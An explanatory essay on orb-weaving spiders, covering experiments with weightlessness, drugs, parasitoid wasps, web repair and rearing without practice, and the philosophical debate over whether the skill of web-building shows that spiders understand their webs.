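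Researchers had to send spiders into orbit to remove the effect of gravity, and the first attempts went badly. In 1973, two garden cross spiders built webs on Skylab, the American space station. Only five webs were photographed, none of them completely, and the spiders had no supply of food or water. Irregular webs could have come from thirst as easily as from weightlessness, although popular accounts often treat them as a demonstration of what weightlessness does to a spider. In 2008, two spiders of different species went to the International Space Station. One was a spare, but it escaped into the main chamber, where one spider's web partly destroyed the other's. Fruit fly larvae eventually covered the window.

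The 2011 experiment in *Spiders in space* was better controlled. Two young golden silk orb weavers, *Trichonephila clavipes*, lived in separate chambers on the station, while two others lived in matching chambers on Earth. This species normally puts its hub near the top of the web, so any change in the hub's position would be easy to see. Lamps on one side of each chamber (the top side on Earth) were on for 12 hours a day, and cameras took pictures about every five minutes.

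On Earth, all the webs had the hub near the top, whether the spider started building in the light or in the dark. In orbit, the webs started in the dark were all fairly symmetrical, but some of those started in the light had the hub near the lamps, as though the lamps marked the top. Waiting spiders always faced down on Earth. In orbit, they tended to face away from the lamps when the lamps were on and in no particular direction when the lamps were off. After the lights changed, the spiders kept their previous orientation for up to an hour.

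This finding can be reconciled with Eberhard's unqualified statement that orb weavers do not use visual stimuli in building if we distinguish between seeing the web and sensing where the light comes from. Eberhard and Barrantes describe an orb weaver as "effectively blind with respect to the lines in its web", and compare its tapping legs to a blind man's cane. Such a spider could still tell that one side of its surroundings is brighter. That would help it decide which way is up, and so where to put the hub, but not where to attach the next loop.

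Light also made no detectable difference to the shape of the webs on Earth. Spiders appear to give gravity priority over light when it is available. Eberhard's statement therefore holds for the placement of the sticky spiral, but it is too broad if it covers every decision about the web in all conditions. It also leaves out the decision to start, since the spiders in *Spiders in space* began 63% of their webs within an hour of the lights coming on.

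The researchers suggest that the spiders may have used light in orbit because they already relied on it as a backup on Earth, rather than as a creative solution to building without gravity, which none of their ancestors had done. A spider's gravity sense may depend on small movements between the two parts of its body. These parts move constantly while it builds, so a second way of telling up from down would be useful on Earth too. Light did not replace gravity perfectly, or at least not all the time. On a scale from 0 to 8, the regularity of the webs averaged 2.8 in orbit and 5.6 on Earth, but with only two spiders in each place, the size of this difference is uncertain.

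### Changing the legs

A regrown front leg provides a different test, because the web is normal but the leg the spider measures with has changed. The new leg is shorter, and the strain sensors that help the spider tell how the leg is positioned have a different shape. Vollrath and Krink report that a garden cross spider can still build a working web on the day it moults, before it has ever used the new leg.

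If the spider used its front leg as a simple ruler, a leg of half the length should make some gaps about half as wide, but the real spiral only becomes less regular. Vollrath and Krink explain that the short legs mainly disturb features that depend on measuring angles rather than distances. They suggest that the altered sensors may adjust the signals from the leg, so the brain can go on using its normal program. If so, the brain would not need to detect that the leg had changed. This hypothesis is based on the shape of the sensors, and testing it would require recordings from the nerves.

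Spiders with normal legs also make mistakes. A typical web of *Zygiella x-notata*, a common European orb weaver, contains dozens of small irregularities, though these affect less than 5% of the sticky spiral. In *Behavioural analysis of web building anomalies in the orb-weaving spider Zygiella x-notata*, Toscani, Leborgne and Pasquet (2012) used 17 video recordings to study how these mistakes happen. They compared each of 30 faulty segments, in which the new thread met or stuck to the previous loop, with a normal segment the spider had laid just before it.

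The spiders took about six seconds and made roughly 75 leg movements per segment, whether or not it was faulty. The outer back leg held the next radius in the normal place for 80% or more of the good segments, but for almost none of the faulty ones. Toscani and colleagues conclude that spiders rely on local information when they build the spiral. This may well be right, but the result adds little support for it. The back leg holds the radius close to where the thread will go, so a leg in the wrong place is nearly the same as a thread in the wrong place. The researchers suspect that the mistake starts earlier, when a front leg picks the spot. The more interesting result may be that the spiders did not slow down, which gives no sign that they noticed anything wrong.

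### Drugs and brain damage

Drugs have produced the most famous abnormal webs. In 1948, the zoologist Hans Peters wanted garden cross spiders to build at a more convenient time than the early hours, and asked the pharmacologist Peter Witt for help. Witt gave them amphetamine and later many other drugs, usually in a drop of sugar water. The spiders kept building at the same time, but their webs changed.

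The changes depended on the drug and the dose. With 10 micrograms of caffeine, spiders built smaller webs with uneven radii, but the spiral stayed regular. With 100 micrograms, the whole design became irregular. Small doses of LSD, between 0.1 and 0.3 micrograms, made webs more regular. A drug seems able to disturb one part of the design and leave another mostly intact, which suggests that the spider does not control all the parts in the same way. Vollrath and Krink imitated drug effects in their virtual spider by destabilizing the interaction between its measurements of angle and distance.

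Most people know this research from a set of photographs that NASA scientists published in 1995, in which the spider on caffeine appears to have made a worse web than the spider on marijuana. The pictures often circulate as evidence that coffee is worse for you than illegal drugs. They cannot show this. They usually appear with one web for each drug and no doses, and even sober spiders differ a good deal in how many mistakes they make. The doses matter too. For a spider weighing 100 milligrams, 10 micrograms of caffeine is equivalent, by body weight alone, to about 70 cups of coffee for an adult human. (This is a crude comparison, since spiders and people process caffeine differently, but it gives an idea of the scale.)

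A drug that reaches the whole body is also a poor tool for finding the rules a spider follows. Caffeine could make a spider misjudge an angle, forget the last radius, move its legs unsteadily or lose interest in building, and each of these might produce a ragged web. Witt tried to be more precise by damaging small parts of spiders' brains with a laser and comparing their webs from before and after. Some of the spiders built disturbed webs. This shows that building a normal web depends on the damaged tissue or something connected to it, but not that the tissue contains the rules for building.

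### Wasps that change the web

Parasitoid wasps produce a much more orderly change than drugs do. In Costa Rica, the wasp *Hymenoepimecis argyraphaga* lays an egg on the orb weaver *Leucauge argyra*. The larva clings to the outside of the spider's abdomen and sucks its blood for a week or two, while the spider goes on building normal orbs. On the night the larva is about to kill it, the spider builds a small platform of strong threads with no sticky spiral instead of an orb. The larva then eats the spider and hangs its cocoon from the platform.

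Eberhard, who described the behaviour in 2000, found that the spider's movements are nearly the same as the first steps of one routine from normal building. The spider repeats these steps many times and leaves out almost everything else. Popular accounts instead describe the behaviour as mind control, or say that the wasp makes the spider build a completely new kind of web. When Eberhard removed the larva shortly before the last night, the spider still built the platform, and some spiders later recovered and went back to building something like a normal orb. The larva therefore doesn't need to be present during building, and the likeliest cause is a chemical it has already put into the spider.

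That chemical may be related to moulting. Spiders of the genus *Cyclosa* build a simple resting web before they moult, and those carrying wasp larvae build a similar one for the wasp. Kloss and colleagues (2017) found higher levels of a moulting hormone in parasitized *Cyclosa* that were building altered webs than in healthy spiders or parasitized ones still behaving normally. This fits the idea that the larva triggers an existing routine at the wrong time, although a difference in hormone levels does not prove that the hormone causes the behaviour.

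If this is right, a spider's building routines can run without serving their usual purpose. The spider builds the whole platform, which is well suited to protecting a wasp cocoon, but nobody would say that the spider understands what the platform is for. Natural selection on wasps explains why it suits the cocoon. However, a drugged or parasitized human might also do things she would never otherwise do, and this would not show that she understands nothing when she is well.

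### What spiders do with a broken web

In *The Life of the Spider*, the French naturalist Fabre describes cutting open finished webs to see whether garden spiders would mend them. The spider stretched a thread or two across the gap as a foothold, then went back to waiting for prey. It did not replace the missing radii and spirals. Hingston damaged webs still under construction, and the spiders kept replacing a radius each time he cut it away.

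The stage of building could explain why one spider seems too persistent and the other too careless. While a spider is still laying radii, each cut creates another gap to fill. Once it has finished its web, it no longer responds to gaps in this way. Neither spider needs to consider whether the repair is worth making.

But spiders are not always so limited by the stage they have reached. In other experiments, *Micrathena* repaired frame threads that Eberhard broke during building, but the spider that collapsed its own web did not repair its frame. It came to the damaged area 40 more times, turning back 17 times and crossing the slack radii the other 23. At first it turned back eight times in a row, and by the end it crossed ten times in a row. This looks like adjustment to the damage, perhaps even learning, though we can't be sure from a single spider. After it finished the spiral, it repaired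 the hole in the hub, but the left side of the web still had no proper frame.

A spider that understood its web might still not fix the frame first, because leaving damage alone can be sensible. Many orb weavers replace their webs every night, making silk takes considerable resources, and building exposes the spider to predators. A fisherman who understands nets well might likewise leave a hole in one he plans to throw away tomorrow. Fabre's spiders might have been making a good decision, or they might have had no rule for mending a finished web, and their behavior would look the same in either case.

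The successes are just as hard to interpret. Fabre noticed that a garden spider bridges a gap with a doubled line if it can drop far enough, and otherwise lets a thread with a bushy tuft at the end float across. A person who switched methods like this would probably know why the first had failed, but the spider may only need a rule that links a short drop to a floating thread. Similarly, its ability to cope with a short leg, a swaying frame or a missing loop shows that its rules tolerate a good deal of abnormal input, but not that it knows what the adjustments are for.

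A more revealing test would use faults that feel alike to the spider's legs but differ in how much prey they let through. A spider that repaired the serious faults and ignored the harmless ones would be responding to something beyond the immediate feel of the threads. We would still need to know whether it had lost prey through similar holes before to interpret that result.

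## Raising spiders without practice and testing what they learn

Knowing what a spider could have learned from earlier webs helps in interpreting what it does with a damaged one. A garden cross spider that builds most nights has had many chances to learn by adulthood. Researchers have therefore raised spiders without room to build, then given them space for a web.

### The first web

Petrusewiczowa in 1938 and Mayer in 1953 kept young spiders in tubes too small for a web. *The importance of communal experience to survival for spiderlings of Araneus diadematus* (Burch, 1979) reports that the spiders' first webs after release seemed normal. Burch does not mention how many spiders they used or what they measured, so the webs may have differed slightly from normal ones.

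These spiders already had one kind of experience with silk. After leaving the egg sac, garden cross spiderlings spend several days together on a shared sheet of threads, where they sometimes make movements that resemble orb building. To test whether this could serve as practice, Burch separated the eggs and raised some spiders alone in small vials, so they never met their siblings or joined a shared web. Each spider then got its own frame, and Burch compared the second webs of the isolated and group-raised spiders on 25 measurements.

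The isolated spiders built working orbs. In one experiment, their sticky spirals were more regular than those of the group-raised spiders, and their hubs were closer to the middle. Burch attributes this to the isolated spiders growing up more slowly, since the webs of garden cross spiders normally become less regular and less symmetrical with age.

Burch measured second webs, so each spider had already built one orb. Petrusewiczowa and Mayer looked at first webs, but their spiders had lived on a shared web. Together, the studies make it unlikely that spiders need either kind of practice, although a better test would measure the first webs of spiders that had neither.

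Longer confinement does make a difference. Reed, Witt and colleagues (1970), in *Experience and the orb web*, kept garden cross spiders in tubes for between three weeks and 194 days, in some cases from before their first web. After release, the spiders' first webs were always smaller than those of littermates raised in large frames. The confined spiders' glands were also making silk more slowly. When the researchers repeatedly pulled thread out of the glands before releasing the spiders, the webs were as large as those of the littermates. Since pulling out silk gives a spider no practice at web-building, the smaller webs seem to have been caused by a shortage of silk rather than a lack of practice.

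### Practice and the shape of the web

In *The role of experience in web-building spiders (Araneidae)* (1999), Heiling and Herberstein measured how much of each web lay above and below the hub, because webs of the same total size can differ in shape. They raised the orb weaver *Larinioides sclopetarius* from eggs, some in enclosures with room for a web and others in small cups filled with paper strips. As adults, all the spiders spent ten days in cups and then moved to large enclosures, where the researchers measured their first five webs.

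| | 16 practised spiders | 10 unpractised spiders | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web area (square metres) | 0.027 | 0.019 | No |
| Length of sticky thread (metres) | 8.52 | 6.61 | No |
| Area above the hub divided by area below | 0.44 | 0.55 | Yes (p = 0.022) |
| Sticky thread above the hub divided by thread below | 0.26 | 0.35 | Yes (p = 0.049) |

Both groups built complete webs with a larger lower part, but the difference between top and bottom was greater in the practised spiders. Since a larger lower part probably helps catch prey, Heiling and Herberstein suggest that spiders gradually improve their webs through experience.

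The experiment does not show that practice at building webs was responsible. The practised spiders had also spent months catching live flies in their webs and had lived in much larger spaces. More than 99% of the spiderlings died before adulthood, and those that survive in cups may differ from those that survive in enclosures.

*Does building activity influence web construction and web characteristics* (2014) describes a later experiment with 223 wild-caught *Zygiella x-notata* females. About half spent 12 weeks in boxes too small for a web, while the others lived in large frames. The researchers compared 25 spiders from each group that built webs both before and after this period. The groups did not differ significantly in the amount of silk, the number of radii or the number of mistakes, but the spiders without practice built more asymmetric webs, a difference in the opposite direction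 from the earlier result.

These spiders had built webs in the wild, so the experiment tested whether they lose the skill without practice, not whether they need practice to acquire it. After 12 weeks, the boxed spiders built smaller webs with more mistakes, but so did the control group in frames. Without that control group, the decline would have looked like a loss of skill, but the most likely cause is age.

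### What else can look like learning

Growth can easily be mistaken for learning. Heavier spiders build webs with a relatively larger lower part, as *Effect of spider’s weight on signal transmittance in vertical orb webs* notes. A researcher who measured a young spider's webs every month might therefore think the spider was learning to build a better trap when it was only getting heavier.

Comparing spiders of the same age does not fully solve this problem. In *Body, web-building and feeding characteristics of males of the spider Araneus diadematus* (1973), Ramousse reports that some males from one egg sac matured in about 82 days, while their brothers took about 203. The fast growers also ate more and built more than twice as often. Ramousse fed the spiders only when they had built a web, so practice, food and growth were correlated. If the frequent builders had made different webs, any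 of the three could have been the cause.

One way to separate learning from growth is to vary an animal's experience both within a stage of growth and across a moult. Rittinger, Rodríguez and Escalante (2024) did this in *Heuristic test reveals little effect of learning and maturation* by changing how difficult and how familiar the prey was for young *Physocyclus globosus*, which are not orb weavers. Wrapping familiar prey faster before the moult would suggest learning, while getting faster after it, even with unfamiliar prey, would suggest maturation. Both learning and maturation had little effect.

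Hunger and silk supply matter because they change from day to day. Ramousse mentions that heavily fed spiders may not build for several days, while hungry ones build almost every day. After an experiment, a spider may be hungrier or have more silk than before, and its next web may differ for that reason alone.

Spiders also respond directly to where they are. A spider in a small frame builds a small web without necessarily having learned anything. To show learning, researchers must find that spiders with different pasts build differently in the same conditions. Ades tested this in *Orb-web building as an instinct* (1995) with *Argiope argentata*, a large orb weaver. Some spiders lived for a long period in large frames and others in small ones, and then all of them built in a frame of intermediate size. Their earlier frames did not have the expected effect on their webs.

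### Remembering where the food was

Heiling and Herberstein's second experiment is better evidence of learning. They gave 13 *Argiope keyserlingi* and 23 young *L. sclopetarius* the same amount of food every day, but put the flies above the hub for some spiders and below it for others. Over six webs, the spiders fed below the hub enlarged the lower part, while those fed above it built more symmetrical webs. The two groups gained similar weight, and their webs had similar areas and amounts of sticky thread. Growth, hunger, silk supply and the site are therefore unlikely to explain the difference in shape.

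The researchers collapsed each web after feeding, and the spider built the next one hours later. The spider is unlikely to be able to tell from a collapsed web where it caught its last fly, so it probably has to retain this information itself. It would only need to retain a slight tendency to build further in the direction of recent meals.

Nakata (2013), in *Spatial learning affects thread tension control in orb-web spiders*, found a similar effect on how spiders use a finished web. *Cyclosa octotuberculata* tightens its web's radii by pulling on them with its legs while it waits. Spiders that had caught prey only to the sides of the hub pulled harder on the sideways radii than spiders that had caught prey only above and below it. Nakata interprets this as the spiders anticipating where prey will arrive next. In both experiments, the spiders seem to learn about their prey rather than how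 to build.

### Building in an awkward place

Spiders might also learn to build in places that don't suit their usual methods. In *Evidence of learning in the web construction of the spider Argiope argentata*, Nogueira and Ades (2012) studied 19 wild-caught females of this species, which normally builds upright webs. The spiders lived in flat boxes. When the researchers laid a box on its side, it was only 5 centimetres high, so any orb had to be nearly horizontal, and the spider could no longer use gravity to tell which side of the web was the top.

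At first, many of the spiders produced only a tangle of threads. Of these 11, 10 built at least a rudimentary web on their next attempt, but the old tangle was still in the box and might have given them something to build on. In a later, more important comparison, the researchers stood the boxes upright, let the spiders build normal webs, removed the threads and laid the boxes down again. The spiders then started building much sooner than they had the first time the boxes were horizontal, and their first structures were better.

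The spiders mainly became more likely to get as far as an orb. When Nogueira and Ades compared only the nine spiders that built at least a basic orb both times, they found no significant improvement. They suggest that the spiders learned something about the early stages, such as where to attach the first threads. This would explain why a spider sometimes went straight from a tangle to a nearly complete web, since the later stages can go ahead once there is a suitable frame.

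However, the experiment had no separate control group. The spiders were older the second time and had spent longer in the laboratory. Nogueira and Ades argue that age should have made the webs worse, and that a spider could be calmer in a horizontal box only if it remembered having been in one. This is reasonable, but getting used to a strange box is different from learning how to build in it. A useful control would keep other spiders in upright boxes for the same length of time and then lay their boxes down for the first time.

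In *The mechanism behind plasticity of web-building behavior in an orb spider*, Hesselberg (2014) distinguishes two ways behaviour can be flexible. An animal may change slowly as experience alters its nervous system, or it may already have the necessary neural pathways and switch between responses immediately. If *Eustala illicita* learns to fit its web to a frame, its second web should fit better than its first. Hesselberg found no such improvement when the spiders had to build in small frames.

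The 29 spiders in the experiment had spent a week in frames 30 centimetres square. Five then moved to new frames of the same size, and the others moved to frames half as wide, half as high or both. Spiders in the smaller frames immediately changed the shape of their webs and used more of the available space. Their second webs were no better than their first. Only one of 16 comparisons of individual features showed a significant difference, about what we would expect by chance.

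Hesselberg concludes that the spiders probably rely on an immediate response, but calls the experiment a relatively weak test of learning in general. The groups were small, and the spiders came from the wild, where they might have learned to deal with cramped sites. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues put tiny *Leucauge* spiderlings in cylinders. These spiderlings had less time to learn beforehand, but they also came from the field and may have built webs before.

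Even the first web in a new frame may depend on something the spider learned shortly before it started building. *Exploration behaviour and behavioural flexibility in orb-web spiders* considers whether an exploring spider measures the site and forms something like a map of it, or picks up only simple yes-or-no information and then uses the threads it has already laid to guide the rest of the work. Comparing first and second webs cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the spider can explore before both.

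The results from *Argiope* and *Eustala* are compatible. *Eustala* lives crowded together on acacia trees and probably often has to build in cramped sites, so an immediate response would be useful. *Argiope argentata* rarely builds horizontally in the wild. Spiders may have ready-made responses to common problems and also be able to learn, slowly and imperfectly, to cope with rare ones.

### Is web-building innate?

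Heiling and Herberstein infer from their unpractised spiders that web-building has "a substantial genetic, and thus innate, component". Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such inferences are justified.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that raising animals without relevant experience could reveal which behaviour was innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that an animal raised in isolation is isolated from only some things, and that we need to ask which. For example, a newly hatched chick can peck without having practised, but its heartbeat moved its head up and down inside the egg, which may help pecking develop. Similarly, a spider raised in a tube can still walk, feel gravity and handle silk, and Heiling and Herberstein's unpractised spiders could attach threads to the paper strips in their cups. These experiments show that spiders can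 build an orb without having built one before, but they don't rule out a role for other experience.

Lorenz later replied that the important question is how the behaviour comes to fit the animal's surroundings. A spider that has lived in a tube can build a web that stops flying insects well, although nothing in the tube could have taught it how insects fly. The best explanation for this fit is natural selection on the spider's ancestors. This is a good argument about the overall design of the orb, but it is much weaker for features such as the size of the lower part, which also depends on where the spider has recently caught prey.

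Genetic studies do not settle the question either. Burch cites estimates that the size of garden cross spiders' webs is highly heritable, the spacing of the loops about half as heritable, and the position of the hub hardly heritable at all. Heritability measures how far *differences* between individuals are due to genetic differences, so the low estimate for the hub does not show that spiders learn where to put it. The number of legs people have is not learned, but it is not very heritable either, because most differences in it are due to accidents.

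"Innate" can mean several things. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that people use it to mean that a trait is typical of the species, hard to change, or part of how the animal is designed to be, and that they wrongly assume these go together. Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson reviewed many proposed definitions in 2006 and found problems with all of them. In spiders, a trait can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. For example, some spiders that specialise in eating ants or termites may be born preferring that prey, but Japyassú and Laland describe how they come to prefer fruit flies, a less nutritious food, if they grow up eating them.

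The word "innate" is therefore safer in a narrow sense, for what develops normally without the relevant practice or example. The basic design of the orb is innate in this sense. The order of building probably is too, although these studies mostly measured finished webs instead of recording unpractised spiders as they built. There is good evidence that experience adjusts the balance between the upper and lower parts of the web, and weaker evidence that it helps spiders build in unusual places.

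### What a skill's origin says about understanding

We cannot tell whether a spider understands a skill just from knowing whether the skill is innate or learned. Many children learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, without any idea why this works. Now suppose a child could explain why levers work, and use new kinds of lever for the right reasons, without any teaching or practice. It would be odd to deny that she understood levers just because she hadn't learned about them.

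Learning could still be evidence of understanding if it showed that a spider had learned why its web works. The experiments on prey location don't show this, because the spiders may simply build more web in the direction where they last ate. Researchers could test this explanation by letting flies hit the lower part of the web but feeding the spider above the hub. If the spider then enlarged the lower part, it would be responding to where the web stops prey rather than to where it was fed. Even then, the spider might be following a simple rule about vibrations.

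The most suggestive result comes from Reed and colleagues, who found that spiders that had never caught anything in a web ignored the flies in their own webs as adults. Heiling and Herberstein's unpractised spiders lost weight during the experiment, and the researchers suspect that they too were failing to catch prey. Reed's result shows that a spider can build a normal web without being able to use it, and it is hard to believe that such a spider builds its web because it understands that webs catch flies. The result does not show what an ordinary spider understands, since an ordinary spider does attack the flies it catches.

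## Whether skilled building is evidence of understanding

A spider that ignores the flies in its own web seems unlikely to understand its work, but people who think spiders do understand their work usually cite more impressive behavior. In *Animal Architects* (2007), the biologist James Gould and the science writer Carol Grant Gould argue that spiders cope with unfamiliar conditions too well to be merely following inherited steps.

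### The argument from unfamiliar conditions

The Goulds do not credit every clever-looking animal with insight. Derbyshire's *Of spiders and men*, a critical review of their book, describes their example of a goose that rolls a stray egg back into its nest. The goose will do the same with a grapefruit, and once it has started, it finishes the movement even if someone takes the egg away. The Goulds accept that this is automatic. They think spiders are different because no two sites for a web are the same, and because spiders have built webs in orbit even though they normally use gravity to place the bottom radius.

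Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Orb weavers build working webs in conditions that neither they nor their ancestors have met, such as weightlessness.
2. An animal that only carried out an inherited series of steps would fail in such conditions.
3. So orb weavers have a goal, the finished web, and choose their steps in order to reach it.
4. An animal that chooses its steps in order to reach a goal has some understanding of what it is doing.
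5. So orb weavers have some understanding of what they are doing.

In a more favourable review, *Not so dumb*, Michie (2007) gives a version of the argument based on repair. If an experimenter destroyed a few key threads and the spider carried on with its programme, the web would soon become a tangle. Spiders repair such damage, so Michie concludes that their nervous systems must store a model of the finished web.

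Both versions leave out a third possibility, that spiders follow rules that respond to cues. The averaging rule in the invented example shrinks a bulge in the spiral without any model of the web. Hingston's spiders could have replaced each missing radius just by responding to a wide gap. An inherited programme would fail in new conditions if it didn't respond to the spider's surroundings, but the building rules biologists propose for spiders respond to them constantly.

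Weightlessness seems harder to explain this way. Michie complains that the Goulds say spiders handle it with "positive nonchalance" but never explain how. Derbyshire suggests that spiders often tumble through the air, so brief weightlessness is nothing new to them. This seems weak, since a fall is over quickly and being used to falling would not help a spider decide where to put the hub. The later experiment on the space station suggests a better answer, that the spiders used light to tell up from down and probably already relied on it as a backup on Earth. An animal can therefore cope with a completely new situation by using familiar cues.

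Having a goal is also doubtful evidence of understanding. Suppose a man assembling a bookcase checks it against the picture on the box, notices that he has missed a shelf, and goes back to fit it. He has a goal and a model of the finished product, but he may not know that the thin back panel stops the bookcase from leaning sideways. Similarly, a spider with a picture of the finished web in its head might know what a web should be like without knowing why such a web catches flies.

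The comparative psychologist Nicola Clayton, reviewing the Goulds' *Animal Architects*, could not find a clear explanation of what they meant by "planning". In her field, she writes, it usually means acting now for a future need that is independent of the animal's current ones. The action should also be new, to rule out seasonal responses and behavior learned by trial and error. A spider building its usual web would not meet this definition, even though the web will catch prey later.

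### Reasons that nobody has in mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career attacking the assumption behind arguments like the Goulds'. In 1868, a critic of Darwin complained that, according to the theory of natural selection, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), replies that the theory does say this, and that it is true. He calls this "competence without comprehension", using "comprehension" to mean understanding.

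Competence without comprehension is counterintuitive partly because of how people learn. The blog post *competence without comprehension* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Dennett says we send children to school hoping they will become competent by first learning to comprehend. He thinks this is almost always the right approach for people. It is a mistake to assume that all advanced competence must develop the same way.

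Dennett's main example is the food sieve of the caddis fly larva, a small net that the larva builds underwater to strain food from the water. The sieve resembles a lobster trap, and there are good reasons for the features of both. People have thought about the reasons for the lobster trap's features, and one inventor explained them in a patent application. Neither the larva nor natural selection, which has no mind, has thought about the reasons for the sieve's features. Larvae with better sieves left more offspring. Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons why a design works that no one needs to represent.

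Behaviour can have a free-floating rationale too. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which gets it more food. The chick benefits whether or not it knows why it does this, and in Dennett's phrase it has no "Need to Know". Zschokke's explanations of the orb web fit this pattern well. The radii are stiff and the spirals stretchy for a good reason, but that reason could have shaped the web without any spider knowing it.

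A good design is not evidence that its builder understood it, even when the builder is human. Dennett admits that some features of lobster traps may have come from blind trial and error over the centuries. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) goes further and objects to Dennett's contrast between a termite mound, which no termite designed, and Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which Dennett says Gaudí thought out in advance. The paper argues that Dennett, having rejected a far-sighted designer for nature, accepts one too readily for human artefacts.

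However, free-floating rationales do not show that spiders *lack* understanding, since a reason can explain a design and also be in the builder's mind. To conclude that spiders lack it, Dennett needs a rule about what to assume when the evidence fits both possibilities. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, quotes his rule that if we can explain a competence without appealing to comprehension, we should not attribute comprehension. She compares it to the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's principle that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

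Clatterbuck argues that such rules depend on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds exist and how they evolved. The primatologist Frans de Waal, for example, thinks it is simpler to assume that chimpanzees who behave like us have similar psychological processes. His argument is much stronger for chimpanzees than for spiders, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than half a billion years ago. Clatterbuck also notes that few if any individual actions require a sophisticated mind. If we can always invent a simple mechanism for each action after the fact, Dennett's rule would never let us attribute understanding to anyone, including people. To compare explanations fairly, we have to ask which one predicts what the animal will do when conditions change again.

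Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, describes a lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis, which we should assume until there is evidence against it. This is a reasonable starting point for spiders, but the absence of such evidence means little if nobody has run an experiment that could have produced it.

Dennett also argues that comprehension comes in degrees. He calls it "partial and variable, even in our own species", and sees no principled way to say how much people must know to understand their own concepts. He thinks that the more an animal or machine can do, the less convincing it is to insist that it comprehends nothing. He describes the stages using four simplified kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures have behaviour that natural selection has fixed, while Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can test an action on an internal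 model before trying it, and Gregorian creatures think with tools such as words.

An orb weaver seems to be mostly Darwinian, with some Skinnerian learning about where its food arrives. The Goulds might reply that if comprehension comes in degrees, a spider that uses a dozen or more cues must have a little. But an animal can use more cues without coming any closer to knowing why the result works.

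### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

For about thirty years, Dennett illustrated mindless skill with a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, and then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the story, this once happened forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

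*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote back to Fabre, who did report the forty repetitions in 1879. A few lines later, Fabre reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon stopped checking and dragged the cricket straight in. Other researchers got mixed results too.

| Researcher | Wasps | What happened when the researcher kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre (1879) | *Sphex* in several colonies | One wasp checked again forty times, but wasps in another colony stopped after a few trials |
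| George and Elizabeth Peckham (1900) | One American *Sphex* | She dragged the prey straight in after 4, 4 and 7 moves on different days |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann (1985) | 31 *Sphex* | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke out of the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

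The engineer Dean Wooldridge brought the story to cognitive scientists in a 1963 book. His probable source, a biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, describes the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Philosophers then repeated it for decades as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps.

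The repeated checks may serve a purpose. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the trip inside to turn around, so they cannot skip it. Brockmann thought that checking again was probably useful because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away on its own. After six failures, she grabbed it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the opening, and held it there with her legs while she turned around.

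Keijzer suggests that people kept telling the one-sided version because it suited both those who think human minds are nothing like those of insects and those who think human minds are mechanisms too. Another possible reason is that people seem to stop seeing something as an agent once they can control it. In an experiment Keijzer cites, moving shapes that normally looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. Derbyshire's 2007 reply to the Goulds still used the one-sided version, in which the wasp repeats her check until both she and Fabre are exhausted.

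This removes a vivid example that seemed to show insects are mindless, and it is a reason to be suspicious of vivid stories about spiders too. It does not refute Dennett, because free-floating rationales do not depend on wasps behaving rigidly. It also does not show that the more flexible wasps understood what was happening, since an urge to check might fade with repetition.

Accounts of spiders in space vary a good deal, even when they describe the same flight. The Goulds were referring to the space shuttle when they wrote of nonchalance. Describing the earlier flight on Skylab, NASA's *Skylab* mentions "initial disoriented attempts" before the spiders built nearly normal webs, while Central Maine, a local news site, reports that four of the five webs appeared unusually small and irregular. Because the photographs are so incomplete, a writer can make the spiders look either ingenious or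 helpless.

Good records do not prevent the problem either. Yale Scientific and Inside Science interpreted the same recordings of *Uloborus diversus*, one as a sign that spiders have a plan and the other as a sign that they do not. Eberhard's *Micrathena*, whose frame collapsed, could easily become another *Sphex*. One author might write that it learned to cross the slack threads, and another that it never thought to fix its frame. Both would be describing one animal on one web, so neither could say what most spiders would do.

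### Tests for an animal that cannot speak

To do better than anecdotes, we need to know what would count as evidence of understanding why. Belkoniene (2022), in *The rational dimension of understanding*, observes that we normally expect someone who understands why something is so to be able to give an answer she is justified in accepting. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists several abilities. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the result from the reason, or the reason from the result, and do the same in similar cases.

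If these accounts required speech, every spider would fail and we would learn nothing about spiders. But some of the abilities Hills describes could show up in behaviour, especially working out what will happen in a similar case. The philosopher Stephen Grimm's account is easier to apply. He describes understanding as a grasp of how one thing *depends* on another, which lets someone anticipate how the result would differ if the cause were different. An animal without speech could show this by how it responds when the cause changes.

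The most obvious test of understanding is whether an animal adjusts to a change, but it must adjust for the right reason. Suppose some flies slip between the loops of a web while others hit the threads and tear themselves free. Closer loops would stop the first kind, and stronger or stickier threads would hold the second. A spider that understood its web should respond differently to the two failures, even if both leave it equally hungry. Spiders might have evolved a separate rule for each of these common failures, so the best test would use a failure that none of the spider's ancestors could have met.

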